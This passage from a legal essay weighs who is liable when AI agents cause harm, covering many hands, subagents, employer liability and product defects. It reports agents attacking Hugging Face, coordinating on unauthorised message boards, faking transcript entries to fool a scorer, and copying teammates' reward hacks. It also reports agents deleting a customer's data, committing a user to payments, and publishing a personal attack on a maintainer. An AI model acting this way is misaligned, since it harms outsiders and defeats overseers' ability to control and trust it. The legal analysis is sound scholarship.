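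Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because the plan was deceptive. But none of them alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. A few dropped the idea because reporting wasn't part of their task or because they saw no way to do it, and some raised the problem on the message board instead.

### Who at OpenAI was responsible?

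The responsible organisation is easy to identify under the initiator rule because OpenAI trained the models, set up the test and launched the agents. It was the developer, deployer and initiator, so Hugging Face doesn't need to work out which of those roles caused the harm.

The rule is much less useful inside the company. Whoever launched the ExploitGym runs did not choose Hugging Face as a target, and the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That describes the attack accurately but leaves out the human decisions that made it possible.

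In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the agents overloaded the software store and caused an outage on 4 July. Security staff then rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand its significance, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

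Other people had decided what safeguards the tests would have. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its models in many other settings but not in these evaluations. It concludes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Long before anyone launched the test, OpenAI had also chosen to train models to work in teams, and it believes the agents began to communicate without permission because that habit carried over.

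### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this kind of situation in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). When many people contribute to what an institution does, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person knew and could control. Blaming the whole group treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the policy through. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission contributed to the harm, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

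This approach works reasonably well at OpenAI, though it may excuse a lot of people. The on-call staff in June knew about a message board but perhaps not how far the agents would go. The leaders in July could have kept the tests closed but didn't know about the board. If both groups have an excuse, the people who designed the reporting process are answerable for the failure to get the information from one group to the other.

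OpenAI has responded with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run or approve a restart. After the most serious alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules create organisational accountability and also affect future blame, because someone whose job is to know about a message board will find it harder to claim they didn't know about it.

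The problem of many hands is different from a responsibility gap. At OpenAI, several people had some control, and the difficulty is working out what each of them was obliged to do.

Agents make the problem worse by adding participants that can't be blamed. If an investigator divided responsibility for the Hugging Face attack among 700 agents and a dozen employees by causal contribution, nearly all of it would go to software, and each employee's share would look trivial. That would be a mistake, as it was with drift, because whoever let the run continue is responsible for that decision however many agents took part in the attack.

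### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that enough investigation would always lead back to one bad instruction. In 17 experiments with plans fixed in advance, Vaid tested whether 20,111 agents built on six leading models would learn to cheat from one another.

Each agent had to write a program that would be checked by a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

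An automated check applied the labels, so no person had approved anything. In one experiment, telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat without seeing a teammate cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this helped only partly, because 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is somewhat weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid controlled only the planted cheater's position, and the agents' own behaviour then determined who else had a cheating neighbour.

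All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results can't show how often cheating starts in ordinary work. Behavior also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A firm that knows its model copies bad examples has less excuse when a team of agents built on that model goes wrong.

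Suppose a software company uses such a team, one agent copies a cheat, and the resulting program loses a customer's data. The agent's instructions forbade the cheat, so they aren't the cause. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. With one of the models Vaid tested, 96% of agents cheated after seeing one accepted cheat and 100% after seeing three. If the agent had seen three, it would very probably have cheated without any one of them, so by the usual test none of the three caused the harm.

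In *Kingston v Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with a fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, because otherwise each fire would be an excuse for whoever started the other. By analogy, a company whose agent set a bad example couldn't escape liability by pointing to another company's agent that did the same.

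If one company runs the whole team of agents, the customer knows whom to sue, but anyone looking for a faulty instruction will probably find none. The company chose the model, the shared record and the automatic check that approved bad work. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. The person who typed in the task usually controls none of this, so whoever designed the team is mostly at fault.

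### The law of subagents

People also hand on work they have agreed to do. Suppose a homeowner hires an estate agency to sell her house, and the agency, with her permission, sends a freelancer to show buyers round. The freelancer loses the keys, and the homeowner has to change the locks. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the freelancer is a subagent, a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent had agreed to do for the principal. The agency is responsible to the homeowner for the freelancer's conduct, so she can claim the cost from the agency, which can then try to recover it from the freelancer.

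An agent may appoint a subagent only if it is authorized to, and it has good reason to choose carefully because it will have to answer for a bad choice.

When the appointing agent is software, it can't be held responsible as the middle link. Software doesn't count as a legal agent, since the American Law Institute requires two persons who both consent. Leila's lead agent chose which agents to start and what to tell them, as the estate agency did, but nobody can claim anything from it because it has no money and can't be sued.

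When one firm runs all the agents, a better comparison is a manager who hires a clerk. The clerk works for the company, and the manager isn't liable for the clerk's mistakes merely because the manager did the hiring. The Restatement calls the manager and the clerk coagents. By this analogy, the recruitment agency answers for all 13 agents in Leila's chain, however many levels it has, and nobody has to treat the lead agent as a person. This is also close to the view that a program is its user's tool.

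Responsibility is harder to assign if the lead agent finds help outside the firm. It might pay another company's agent to tidy the address list, and that agent might delete the column recording who had asked not to be contacted. The recruitment agency could sue the other company for breach of contract, provided the lead agent had been able to make a contract on the agency's behalf. The 240 recipients would still complain to the recruitment agency, because its name was on the emails.

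Gabison and Xian argue that a human principal who carelessly picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent picks others, a claim against the principal is more likely to be for negligent supervision. They expect the amount of supervision the law requires to depend on the stakes, with more required for an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials than for one that books a holiday.

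Gabison and Xian also warn that putting liability only on the orchestrator would give nobody a reason to improve the subagents. Courts could divide the loss according to each provider's contribution, but they are reluctant to because the estimates are complicated. When they can't separate the causes, they tend to impose joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full loss from any liable party. Gabison and Xian therefore advise companies to settle their shares by contract in advance. If a system is too opaque for anyone to explain, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which would make negligence work almost like strict liability.

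Their analysis assumed systems of up to a few dozen agents, because they did not expect systems of a hundred or more to be practical soon. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents the following year. Negligent supervision is still a sensible idea at that scale, but the supervisor's duty would have to be to keep monitors working, cap how many agents can start and tightly control what they can reach, since no one could read what each agent is doing.

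### How to make a chain traceable

Tracing starts with giving each agent its own identity. OpenAI's agents had the same credentials for the software store, and a log that contains only a shared credential can't show which agent acted. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs after the July outage.

The system should also record who or what started each new agent, when, and with what brief and permissions. In Leila's case, an investigator could follow these records from the ten agents back through the sending agent and the lead agent to Leila, and would find that her limit disappeared when the lead agent wrote its two briefs.

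Permissions should shrink as they pass down the chain. Researchers at Google described a neat way to ensure this in 2014, with credentials they called macaroons. Suppose the recruitment agency's mail system has a secret key, k, and uses it to issue a credential:

s₀ = H(k, "mail account")

s₁ = H(s₀, "warehouse applicants only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "no more than 300 messages")

H is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The lead agent holds s₁ and gives a subagent s₂, along with the list of restrictions. When the subagent tries to send an email, the mail system starts from k, repeats the steps and checks that the result is s₂. It then enforces both restrictions. The subagent can add a further restriction before passing the credential on, but it can't remove one because it can't work back to s₁. If the mail system had added "nobody on the do-not-contact list" before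 the lead agent received the credential, that restriction would have applied even if a brief left it out.

Tobin South and colleagues extend this sort of control to dealings with outsiders in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). An agent would carry signed credentials that identify the user and the agent and list what the user has allowed the agent to do. A website could check them before accepting an order. The proposal builds on existing standards for website logins. It also includes turning plain-language limits into access rules, which would help people like Leila as long as the translation is right. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative that includes work on identifying and authorising agents.

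Finally, someone has to be able to revoke a permission along with every permission derived from it. But this works only for credentials issued within the chain. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, and within a week agents were entering Hugging Face with other people's passwords, which OpenAI could not revoke.

The agents on the message board developed their own signature scheme after one accidentally posted under another's name. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that published keys. A signature could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not that any human had given that agent the authority to issue orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

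Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, see the same weakness in commercial identity systems. These systems can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose an independent registry to close it. The registry would tie every agent to one or more identified people or companies, and software would check the agent's acts against legal terms while the agent ran. The November 2026 proposal explicitly covers agents that other agents create, including copies that an agent makes of itself.

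A registry like this could help a business decide whether to accept an order from an unfamiliar agent. It would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents posed as ordinary users. Blycha and colleagues, who also discuss California's new lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack, list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical testing as an open question. The registry could also assign responsibility unfairly. If the recruitment agency registered Leila as the person responsible for all 13 agents, it would make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

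### What a complete record would leave open

Somebody also has to read the record. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on site at OpenAI. The company gave them roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

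Few victims could pay for an inquiry like that, and certainly not someone who received one unwanted email about warehouse jobs. Tracing is much cheaper for the company that runs the agents, if it sets up the records before anything goes wrong.

Even a perfect record of the agents' actions can't establish what people should have done. The events of 27 June are very well documented. There was an alert, responders found the cause, and the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. Whether that advice was careless depends on facts that the agents' logs don't contain: how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, what the staff had heard about the message board in May, and whether anyone had told them when a test was worth stopping.

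## Can an employer's liability for employees be extended to AI agents?

To win a negligence claim against OpenAI, Hugging Face would have to show that somebody at OpenAI was careless, and even a complete record of what the agents did may not settle that. People harmed by a company's employee usually have an easier task. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the delivery company on the basis of the driver's mistake, without showing that the company hired, trained or supervised the driver badly. Lawyers call this doctrine respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", and some want to extend it to AI agents.

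Employer liability doesn't follow the rule that the person who starts a task owns the outcome, even when everyone involved is human. If a dispatcher sends out a driver who carelessly injures someone, the company pays, and the dispatcher owes nothing unless the dispatcher was also careless. An office worker who starts an AI agent would be in roughly the dispatcher's position.

### What the cyclist has to show

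The cyclist has to show that the driver was the company's employee, committed a wrong, and was acting within the scope of employment at the time.

Whether a worker is an employee depends mainly on whether the hirer can control how the job is done as well as what the job is. Courts also consider how much skill the work takes, how long the relationship lasts and what the two sides believe it to be. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm chooses the roof but not how the roofers do the work, so the firm is an independent contractor. If a roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by, the roofing firm is generally liable and the homeowner isn't, although there are exceptions for unusually dangerous work and for a homeowner who chose the firm carelessly.

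The driver must also have done something wrong. If the driver was going at a sensible speed and the cyclist swerved into the van, the company has no wrong to answer for.

The hardest part is deciding what falls within the scope of employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said a master would answer for a servant who went out of his way while on the master's business, but not for one on "a frolic of his own". Lawyers still call a small deviation a detour and a complete departure a frolic. A driver who leaves the route to buy a sandwich is on a detour, but taking the van to the seaside for the day is a frolic.

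Forbidding an act doesn't by itself put it outside the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses, but one did so and overturned another company's bus. The court held the company liable because the driver was still doing his job, though in a prohibited way. By the same reasoning, if a human programmer had deleted PocketOS's customers' bookings, PocketOS could not have escaped liability just by pointing to a rule against deleting things.

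*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) tested the limits of scope of employment. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn when a seaman named Lane returned from shore leave late at night, drunk. Along the dock wall, he turned three large wheels about twenty times each, opening valves that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall, and part of the dock sank.

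The government argued, correctly, that Lane had not been trying to serve his employer. Judge Henry Friendly held it liable anyway. He reasoned that an enterprise can't fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and that sailors who live on a ship will sometimes come back to it drunk and do damage. He added that the government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, or had recognised the dock's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him.

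### Why employers pay

The usual reasons for the doctrine are that employers can control the work, that they can spread losses through prices and insurance, and that a business which profits from an activity should bear its typical risks. Friendly relied on the last and was not persuaded that making the government pay would lead to a better use of resources. These reasons can imply different limits on liability. A large company can spread nearly any loss, including the cost of a burnt bar, so loss-spreading alone would not confine liability to the scope of employment.

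Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, adds a reason based on how much of an activity people undertake. Under negligence law, a company that takes enough care on each occasion pays nothing, however many vans it sends out. If it has to pay for every wrongful accident, it also has a reason to consider whether each trip is worth making. This question is more pressing for AI agents than for vans, because companies can start thousands of agents at little cost.

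### Lior's analogy

Lior argues for applying respondeat superior to AI by analogy, starting from the fact that AI systems can't pay for the harm they do. Many employees can't either, and when one of them injures someone, the victim can seek compensation from the employer. Lior thinks the rival analogies lead to much the same result, because lawyers who compare an AI system to a product, an animal or an artificial person still have to find a human or a company that was in control and can compensate the victim.

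It isn't obvious who an AI agent's employer would be. One option, which Lior finds in Israel's agency statute, is whoever sent the AI system on the particular task. This is close to the initiator rule. Lior prefers the American emphasis on control, under which the employer is whoever was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system. A court would decide who that was after each accident. Lior expects it to be the developer more often while a technology is new, and the owner or operator more often once its use is widespread. If several people or companies qualified, the victim could collect the full loss from any of them.

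One of Lior's examples is a security robot that ran over a small child at a Californian shopping centre. If the centre owned the robot, operated it and chose its route, the centre would be the superior. If the designer knew about a fault and hadn't updated the software to fix it, the designer would share the liability, because the centre couldn't have fixed it. If a hacker had taken over the robot, the hacker would be the superior for that accident. But victims rarely find hackers, and an owner can do little to prevent hacking, so Lior would usually hold the designer liable.

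Lior's approach seems fairer than holding whoever started the agent responsible, but it loses the main advantage of the initiator rule, which is that everyone knows in advance who will pay. A shopping centre that can't tell whether it will be held liable as the superior doesn't know how much insurance to buy. Lior accepts this uncertainty because a choice fixed in advance would ignore how much control each party actually had.

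Lior also holds that nothing an AI system does falls outside the scope of its work. Unlike a human employee, who has interests outside work, an AI system has no private life, so everything it does is for its principal. The danger is "excessive loyalty", which leads it to take extreme measures to finish a task. On this view, the superior would answer for everything the system does, and the analogy would lose the limit that stopped the government's liability at the dry dock.

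### Yao's interaction log

Yao starts from the same doctrine and reaches nearly the opposite result. Yao uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which two people who paint a house together fit their plans around each other, adjust when the other changes course, and both know they are doing so. Yao argues that AI agents imitate this well enough for people to trust them as partners, but doesn't claim that software can actually do it. Legal problems start when the imitation fails. Yao's framework sorts interactions into three types, one of which has two forms.

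| Interaction | Who decides what | Legal comparison | Who tends to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | An ordinary product | The maker, if the tool is defective or lacks proper warnings |
| Joint planning, carried out by the agent | The person sets the goal and the agent selects the means | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, and the user if they controlled or knowingly approved the means |
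| Joint planning, carried out by the person | The software recommends and the person acts | A professional who relies on a consultant | The professional, unless the software concealed its uncertainty or sources |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | An employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

Yao uses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) as an example of a person carrying out what software recommends. Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. If the interface had labelled the citations as unverified, the lawyers would be mainly at fault. If it had presented them as decisions retrieved from a database, the developer might also be liable.

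To classify a case, a court would put four questions to the interaction log about the particular step that did the harm:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Was the step high-risk, and did the agent take it without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, has legal consequences or reaches beyond the user's ordinary environment.

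If a chain connects a human goal to the harmful step, the case is joint planning and the contractor comparison applies, even if the agent had no permission for the step. If there is no such chain, or the agent took up a new final aim, the case is drift. High risk doesn't change the category, but it means the product should have made the agent stop and ask. Yao builds this into a wider standard of care for developers.

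### Davos and Shambaugh

The log of Heyneman's run would probably show that the agent agreed to the sponsorship to get him into Davos. The sponsorship was unauthorised but connected to the goal, so Yao treats the case as joint planning. Heyneman decided what he wanted, and the agent worked out how to get it, as a contractor would. Liability may therefore fall on the developer or deployer for offering an agent that could commit people to large payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the liability if he had knowingly let the agent spend money at its own discretion.

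However, the contractor exception concerns wrongs such as careless injuries, and the businessman's natural claim was under a contract. An independent contractor can bind a client to a contract if the client has authorized it, as when a lawyer settles a case for a client. So Yao's classification might protect Heyneman if the agent had defrauded someone, but it doesn't determine whether he owed the sponsorship fee.

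In Yao's analysis, the run that led to the attack on Scott Shambaugh began as joint planning and moved towards drift when the agent responded to a rejected code change with a personal attack. When the agent published the post without anyone reading it first, the question was again whether the product should have required confirmation.

The middle stage is hard to classify. The agent linked to its post under the rejected change, perhaps to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code. If so, the post was a nasty means to the operator's own goal, and the contractor comparison applies. But the agent's log also included the lesson "Fight back". If revenge had become an aim in itself, the case is a frolic. Both readings rest on text the agent generated, so the legal category could depend on how that text happened to describe the agent's actions.

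Assigning liability to "the developer" is also awkward here, because no single developer designed the operator's combination of a free program and several companies' models.

### Does a hands-off user answer for less?

Under Yao's framework, liability tends to shift from the user to the developer as an agent decides more for itself. This is sensible in some ways, because the developer can add a confirmation step for every customer at once, and a user who can't see the agent's choices can't correct them. But it could also reward users for not checking what the agent does.

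Suppose two letting agencies use the same AI agent to arrange locksmiths for empty flats. One manager specifies the address, locksmith and time for each job. The other types "get the locks changed at the empty flats" and leaves the rest to the agent. In both cases, the agent misreads an address and sends a locksmith to a stranger's flat. The stranger comes home to find the key doesn't work and spends £2,000 on a hotel and repairs. If actual control decides liability, the first agency looks like an employer and has to pay even if it wasn't careless. The second looks like a homeowner who hired a roofing firm, and usually doesn't have to pay.

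*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Yao's partial answer is that when someone knowingly puts an agent into autonomous mode, the log records that choice, and a court can treat it as the user's own negligence. But the stranger would then have to prove that the choice was careless, which would not be necessary in a claim against the first agency.

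Ordinary employment law handles this better, because the test is whether the employer had the right to control the work, even if the employer never used it. The hands-off manager could have specified every address, so by analogy that agency should be in the same position as the other one. Heyneman, too, could presumably have told his agent to promise nothing without asking him, so he seems more like an employer than Yao allows.

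However, a user's right to control an agent covers only what the product lets them change. If a company sells a finished service that doesn't let users set a spending limit or require approval, the company has kept the right to control those things. Like a roofing firm, it can also insure itself and include the risk in its prices, so Yao's contractor comparison fits it fairly well. The comparison fits Rathbun's operator badly because the operator could change nearly everything.

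### The missing wrongdoer

Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee committed. For example, a van driver owes cyclists a duty to drive carefully, and the employer can be liable if the driver breaches that duty and injures one. Software has no legal duties, so when an AI agent sends a locksmith to the wrong flat, there seems to be no wrong by the agent for which someone else could be held liable.

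Lior accepts the point and concludes that the principal's liability is primary, since there is nobody else whose liability the principal could be taking on. This matters to the principal, though it might not to the victim, because an employer can in theory recover its loss from a careless employee but can't recover anything from software. Some insurance policies also cover liability for other people's acts but exclude the policyholder's own liability. More importantly, if the principal can be liable without anyone having done wrong, the employer analogy has become plain strict liability.

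The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest a way to keep the requirement of a wrong. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose judging what AI programs do by objective standards and holding the people who design, deploy and use them responsible. They argue that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". A court could ask whether a human clerk who made the same mistake would have been careless. Misreading an address probably would be careless, so the letting agency would pay. If the landlord had supplied a wrong address that any careful clerk would have trusted, the agency would pay only under strict liability.

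This works well for routine office mistakes and less well for behaviour with no human counterpart, such as an agent that makes the same small error in ten thousand accounts within a minute. Some wrongs also depend on a state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin would let courts attribute intent to the program in such cases, for example by presuming that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. That is a fiction, but courts already infer people's intent from their actions because they can't observe intent directly.

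Agency law expects more care from a human agent with special skills. Kolt points out that if courts applied this rule to AI, a specialist medical or legal agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general one doing the same job. Companies like OpenAI and Google might then leave specialist agents to smaller companies that would build them less safely.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued instead that placing an AI system inside a legal entity, such as a company, would give people someone to sue. The company would be the wrongdoer, but it would have only the money its owners had put into it. Unless the law required them to put in enough, owners could use an underfunded company to escape the liability that respondeat superior is supposed to impose.

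A related objection is that the law treats programs as tools. The Restatement (Third) of Agency takes this view, though Kolt notes that it describes the position "at present", which leaves room for change. Scholars disagree on whether the law should change, and Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law may get stronger as agents become more autonomous. But calling an agent a tool doesn't settle who is liable. If the head of a hammer flies off and hits someone, the person holding the hammer isn't automatically liable, because they might have been careless, the hammer might have been defective, or nobody might have been at fault.

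### Can software go on a frolic?

The seaside trip is a frolic because the driver wanted a day out. Under the Restatement, conduct falls outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. This test depends on motive, and software may not have one, so it is hard to see what would count as a frolic by an AI agent. Lior and Yao disagree for this reason. Lior concludes that software never leaves the scope of its work, and Yao concludes that it does so whenever it departs from the plan its user endorsed.

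*Bushey* offers a way to avoid this problem. Friendly asked whether the damage was characteristic of the enterprise, so he didn't need to know why Lane had turned the wheels. A court can ask the same question about an agent without deciding whether it has motives. An agent that negotiates for someone may well promise too much, and an agent told to blog and deal with critics itself may well publish something unfair about one of them. Both risks are typical of the activity, so under this test the harm falls within the scope of employment, and Rathbun's operator would be liable for the attack even if the agent had drifted. Much of what Yao calls a frolic would be more like a detour.

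The test still has limits. If a thief copies the letting agency's agent and runs it on another computer, the harm comes from the thief's enterprise. The case is harder if the agency's own agent breaks into a hospital's computers while looking for a locksmith. That is a typical risk if it is described as an agent working around an obstacle, but not if it is described as a letting agency attacking a hospital. The result depends on how generally the harm is described, the same problem that made foreseeability hard to apply.

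### What disciplines an agent

An employee who keeps making mistakes may lose a bonus, then the job, and in a bad case may be sued. Kolt argues that these methods largely fail with AI agents. Bonuses and penalties don't influence an agent that doesn't value money or fear punishment. Designing an agent to care about its own resources would be worse, because it would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Rewards also can't fix incompetence, which is often the problem, and human monitors can't easily keep up with an agent's speed.

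It is mostly true that software doesn't respond to costs, but this is a weak objection to respondeat superior because the doctrine only depends on the employer responding to them. The cyclist sues the delivery company partly because the driver can't pay, and the company responds to the bill by training its drivers, fitting better brakes or sending out fewer vans. A letting agency that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes can likewise switch to a better model, restrict what the agent may do or stop using it for some jobs.

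Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it to identify harms to avoid and look to engineering for the remedies. In one of their examples, an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning pays $150 for a courier when other services cost $100 and $75. For a human assistant, the legal question afterwards is whether they reasonably believed the choice was authorised, whereas someone can set the limit for software beforehand.

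Much of this limiting can happen in application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests one program will accept from another. An agent can't buy a book from an online shop unless the shop's system accepts the order, and the shop can reject an order that lacks proof of the buyer's authority. Desai and Riedl think such requirements could eventually bind AI agents more tightly than legal duties bind humans, who can always disobey.

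They are right that a limit in the software is more dependable than a threat, but somebody has to build it. Railway's API immediately carried out the request to delete PocketOS's data. Heyneman's agent made its promise in ordinary messages, and no API checks whether the sender of a message can afford what it offers. Liability gives companies a reason to build such limits, so the two approaches work better together than alone.

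### What negligence already covers

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing law can handle most of these cases with little change. To be liable, a deployer needs to foresee only the category of harm, not the exact mistake. Deployers have to choose an agent that suits the job and supervise it with reasonable care. If an agent is too autonomous or opaque to supervise, the court should ask whether it was reasonable to use it at all and to keep using it. Herbosch would relax the standard somewhat for people who have to watch an agent do repetitive work, because nobody can concentrate on that indefinitely.

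Agency law already makes a principal liable for carelessly selecting or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would not require the software to have committed a wrong, so it would avoid the problem of the missing wrongdoer.

To decide how much care is reasonable, Herbosch uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

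B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that it costs the letting agency £5 to have someone check an address, and that without a check the agent sends the locksmith to the wrong flat once in 1,000 jobs. The expected loss is £2,000 ÷ 1,000, or £2 per job, so the agency isn't negligent if it skips the check. If the agent made the mistake once in 200 jobs, the expected loss would be £10 and the agency would have to check.

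In the first version, nobody was careless, and the stranger who couldn't get into the flat loses £2,000. Under respondeat superior, the agency would have to pay if a human clerk who misread the address would have been careless, even though it was reasonable for the agency not to check. The agency may still skip the checks, because they cost more than the mistakes, but it now bears the average loss of £2 per job. If it earns only £1 from each job, it has a reason to stop giving that work to the agent.

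### Liability without the initiator's fault

The stranger could win without finding out which employee typed the instruction or whether the agency had tested the model. The employee who typed it would owe nothing unless they had been careless themselves. So comparing the agent to an employee is most useful when no human made a blameworthy mistake. If an employee did, the agency is already liable for that person under the ordinary doctrine.

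The reasons for the doctrine apply best to businesses. A letting agency can insure itself, add a few pounds to its fees and decide how many jobs to give its agent. Heyneman could do hardly any of that. A family also answers for the nanny it employs, but the argument from spreading losses is weak when the one in the employer's position is a single person with a subscription. The company that sells the subscription can spread losses much better.

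The scope of employment still limits the business's liability, most clearly when a human employee misuses the agent for personal reasons. If an employee of the letting agency uses its AI agent on a Sunday to get the locks changed at an ex-partner's flat, the employee started the agent, chose the harm and had no business purpose. The ex-partner can sue the employee, but would normally have a claim against the agency only if it had been careless about who could use the agent.

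## When does the harm count as a defect in the product?

Product liability is the usual way to make the company that sold an agent pay for the agent's mistakes. It lets people claim from the maker of a defective product, often without proving that anyone was careless. But they have to prove a defect, and harm alone doesn't make an agent defective, just as a kitchen knife isn't defective merely because it cut someone.

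### Three kinds of defect

American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's design. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack and explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler is liable however careful its inspections were. A design defect is in the design, so every unit has it. The third kind, failure to warn, occurs when the maker leaves out a reasonable warning or instruction about a foreseeable risk.

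Most claims about agents will probably have to concern design or warnings, because manufacturing defects are rare in software, where every copy is normally the same. A claimant might argue that a single run of an agent can be defective, like one faulty bottle from a production line, if the developer meant the agent to ask before deleting anything and it usually does, but this time it didn't. If courts accepted that argument, developers would be liable for nearly every bad run, whether or not the design could have been better. But the customer bought access to a model whose behaviour varies, and the same model produced both the bad run and the good ones.

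A failure to warn is easiest to see in the PocketOS case, because Crane, the founder, didn't know that the token his coding agent found could delete anything. A sentence on the screen where PocketOS created the token might have been enough warning. But warnings protect only the people who see them, and Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had no dealings with whoever made the agent.

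### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The test works well when a car's brakes fail at a red light. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases where people know from everyday experience what to expect. They seldom know from experience how a car's frame should behave in a particular collision.

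Few people have everyday experience of AI agents, and much of what consumers expect from them comes from advertising. A customer who has read OpenAI's announcements about its dots will expect them to show some initiative, but is unlikely to expect one to promise to spend thousands of dollars. The test also becomes easier for makers to pass as stories about reckless agents spread, because consumers come to expect less of the agents.

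Under the other test, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts adopted this test for products in 1998. The claimant normally has to propose the alternative, and the court weighs the harm it would have prevented against its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. This is quite close to negligence, except that the court judges the product instead of the people who made it. California lets claimants use either test, but under this one the manufacturer must prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks.

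### The question Heyneman's agent never asked

Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship while he slept. The obvious alternative design would hold any message that commits the user to pay money until the user approves it. Heyneman's lawyer would have to show that the developer could have built this design, that it would have prevented the loss, and that the agent would still have been worth using.

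Coding agents already have something similar. Yao points out that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can require approval before they edit files or run commands. Those checks respond to technical events, which software can detect reliably. But a promise to pay is a sentence in an email, so a second model would have to read the outgoing messages to catch it, and that model would sometimes be wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent writes 500 messages overnight and one of them makes a commitment. The checker catches 95% of commitments and wrongly holds 2% of the other messages. Heyneman would wake up to about 11 held messages:

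499 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.95 ≈ 10.9

He could read those over breakfast. If the checker wrongly held 20%, there would be about 100, and he might approve them all without reading them. So whether the alternative is reasonable depends partly on the checker's error rate, which the developer knows or could measure but the user doesn't know.

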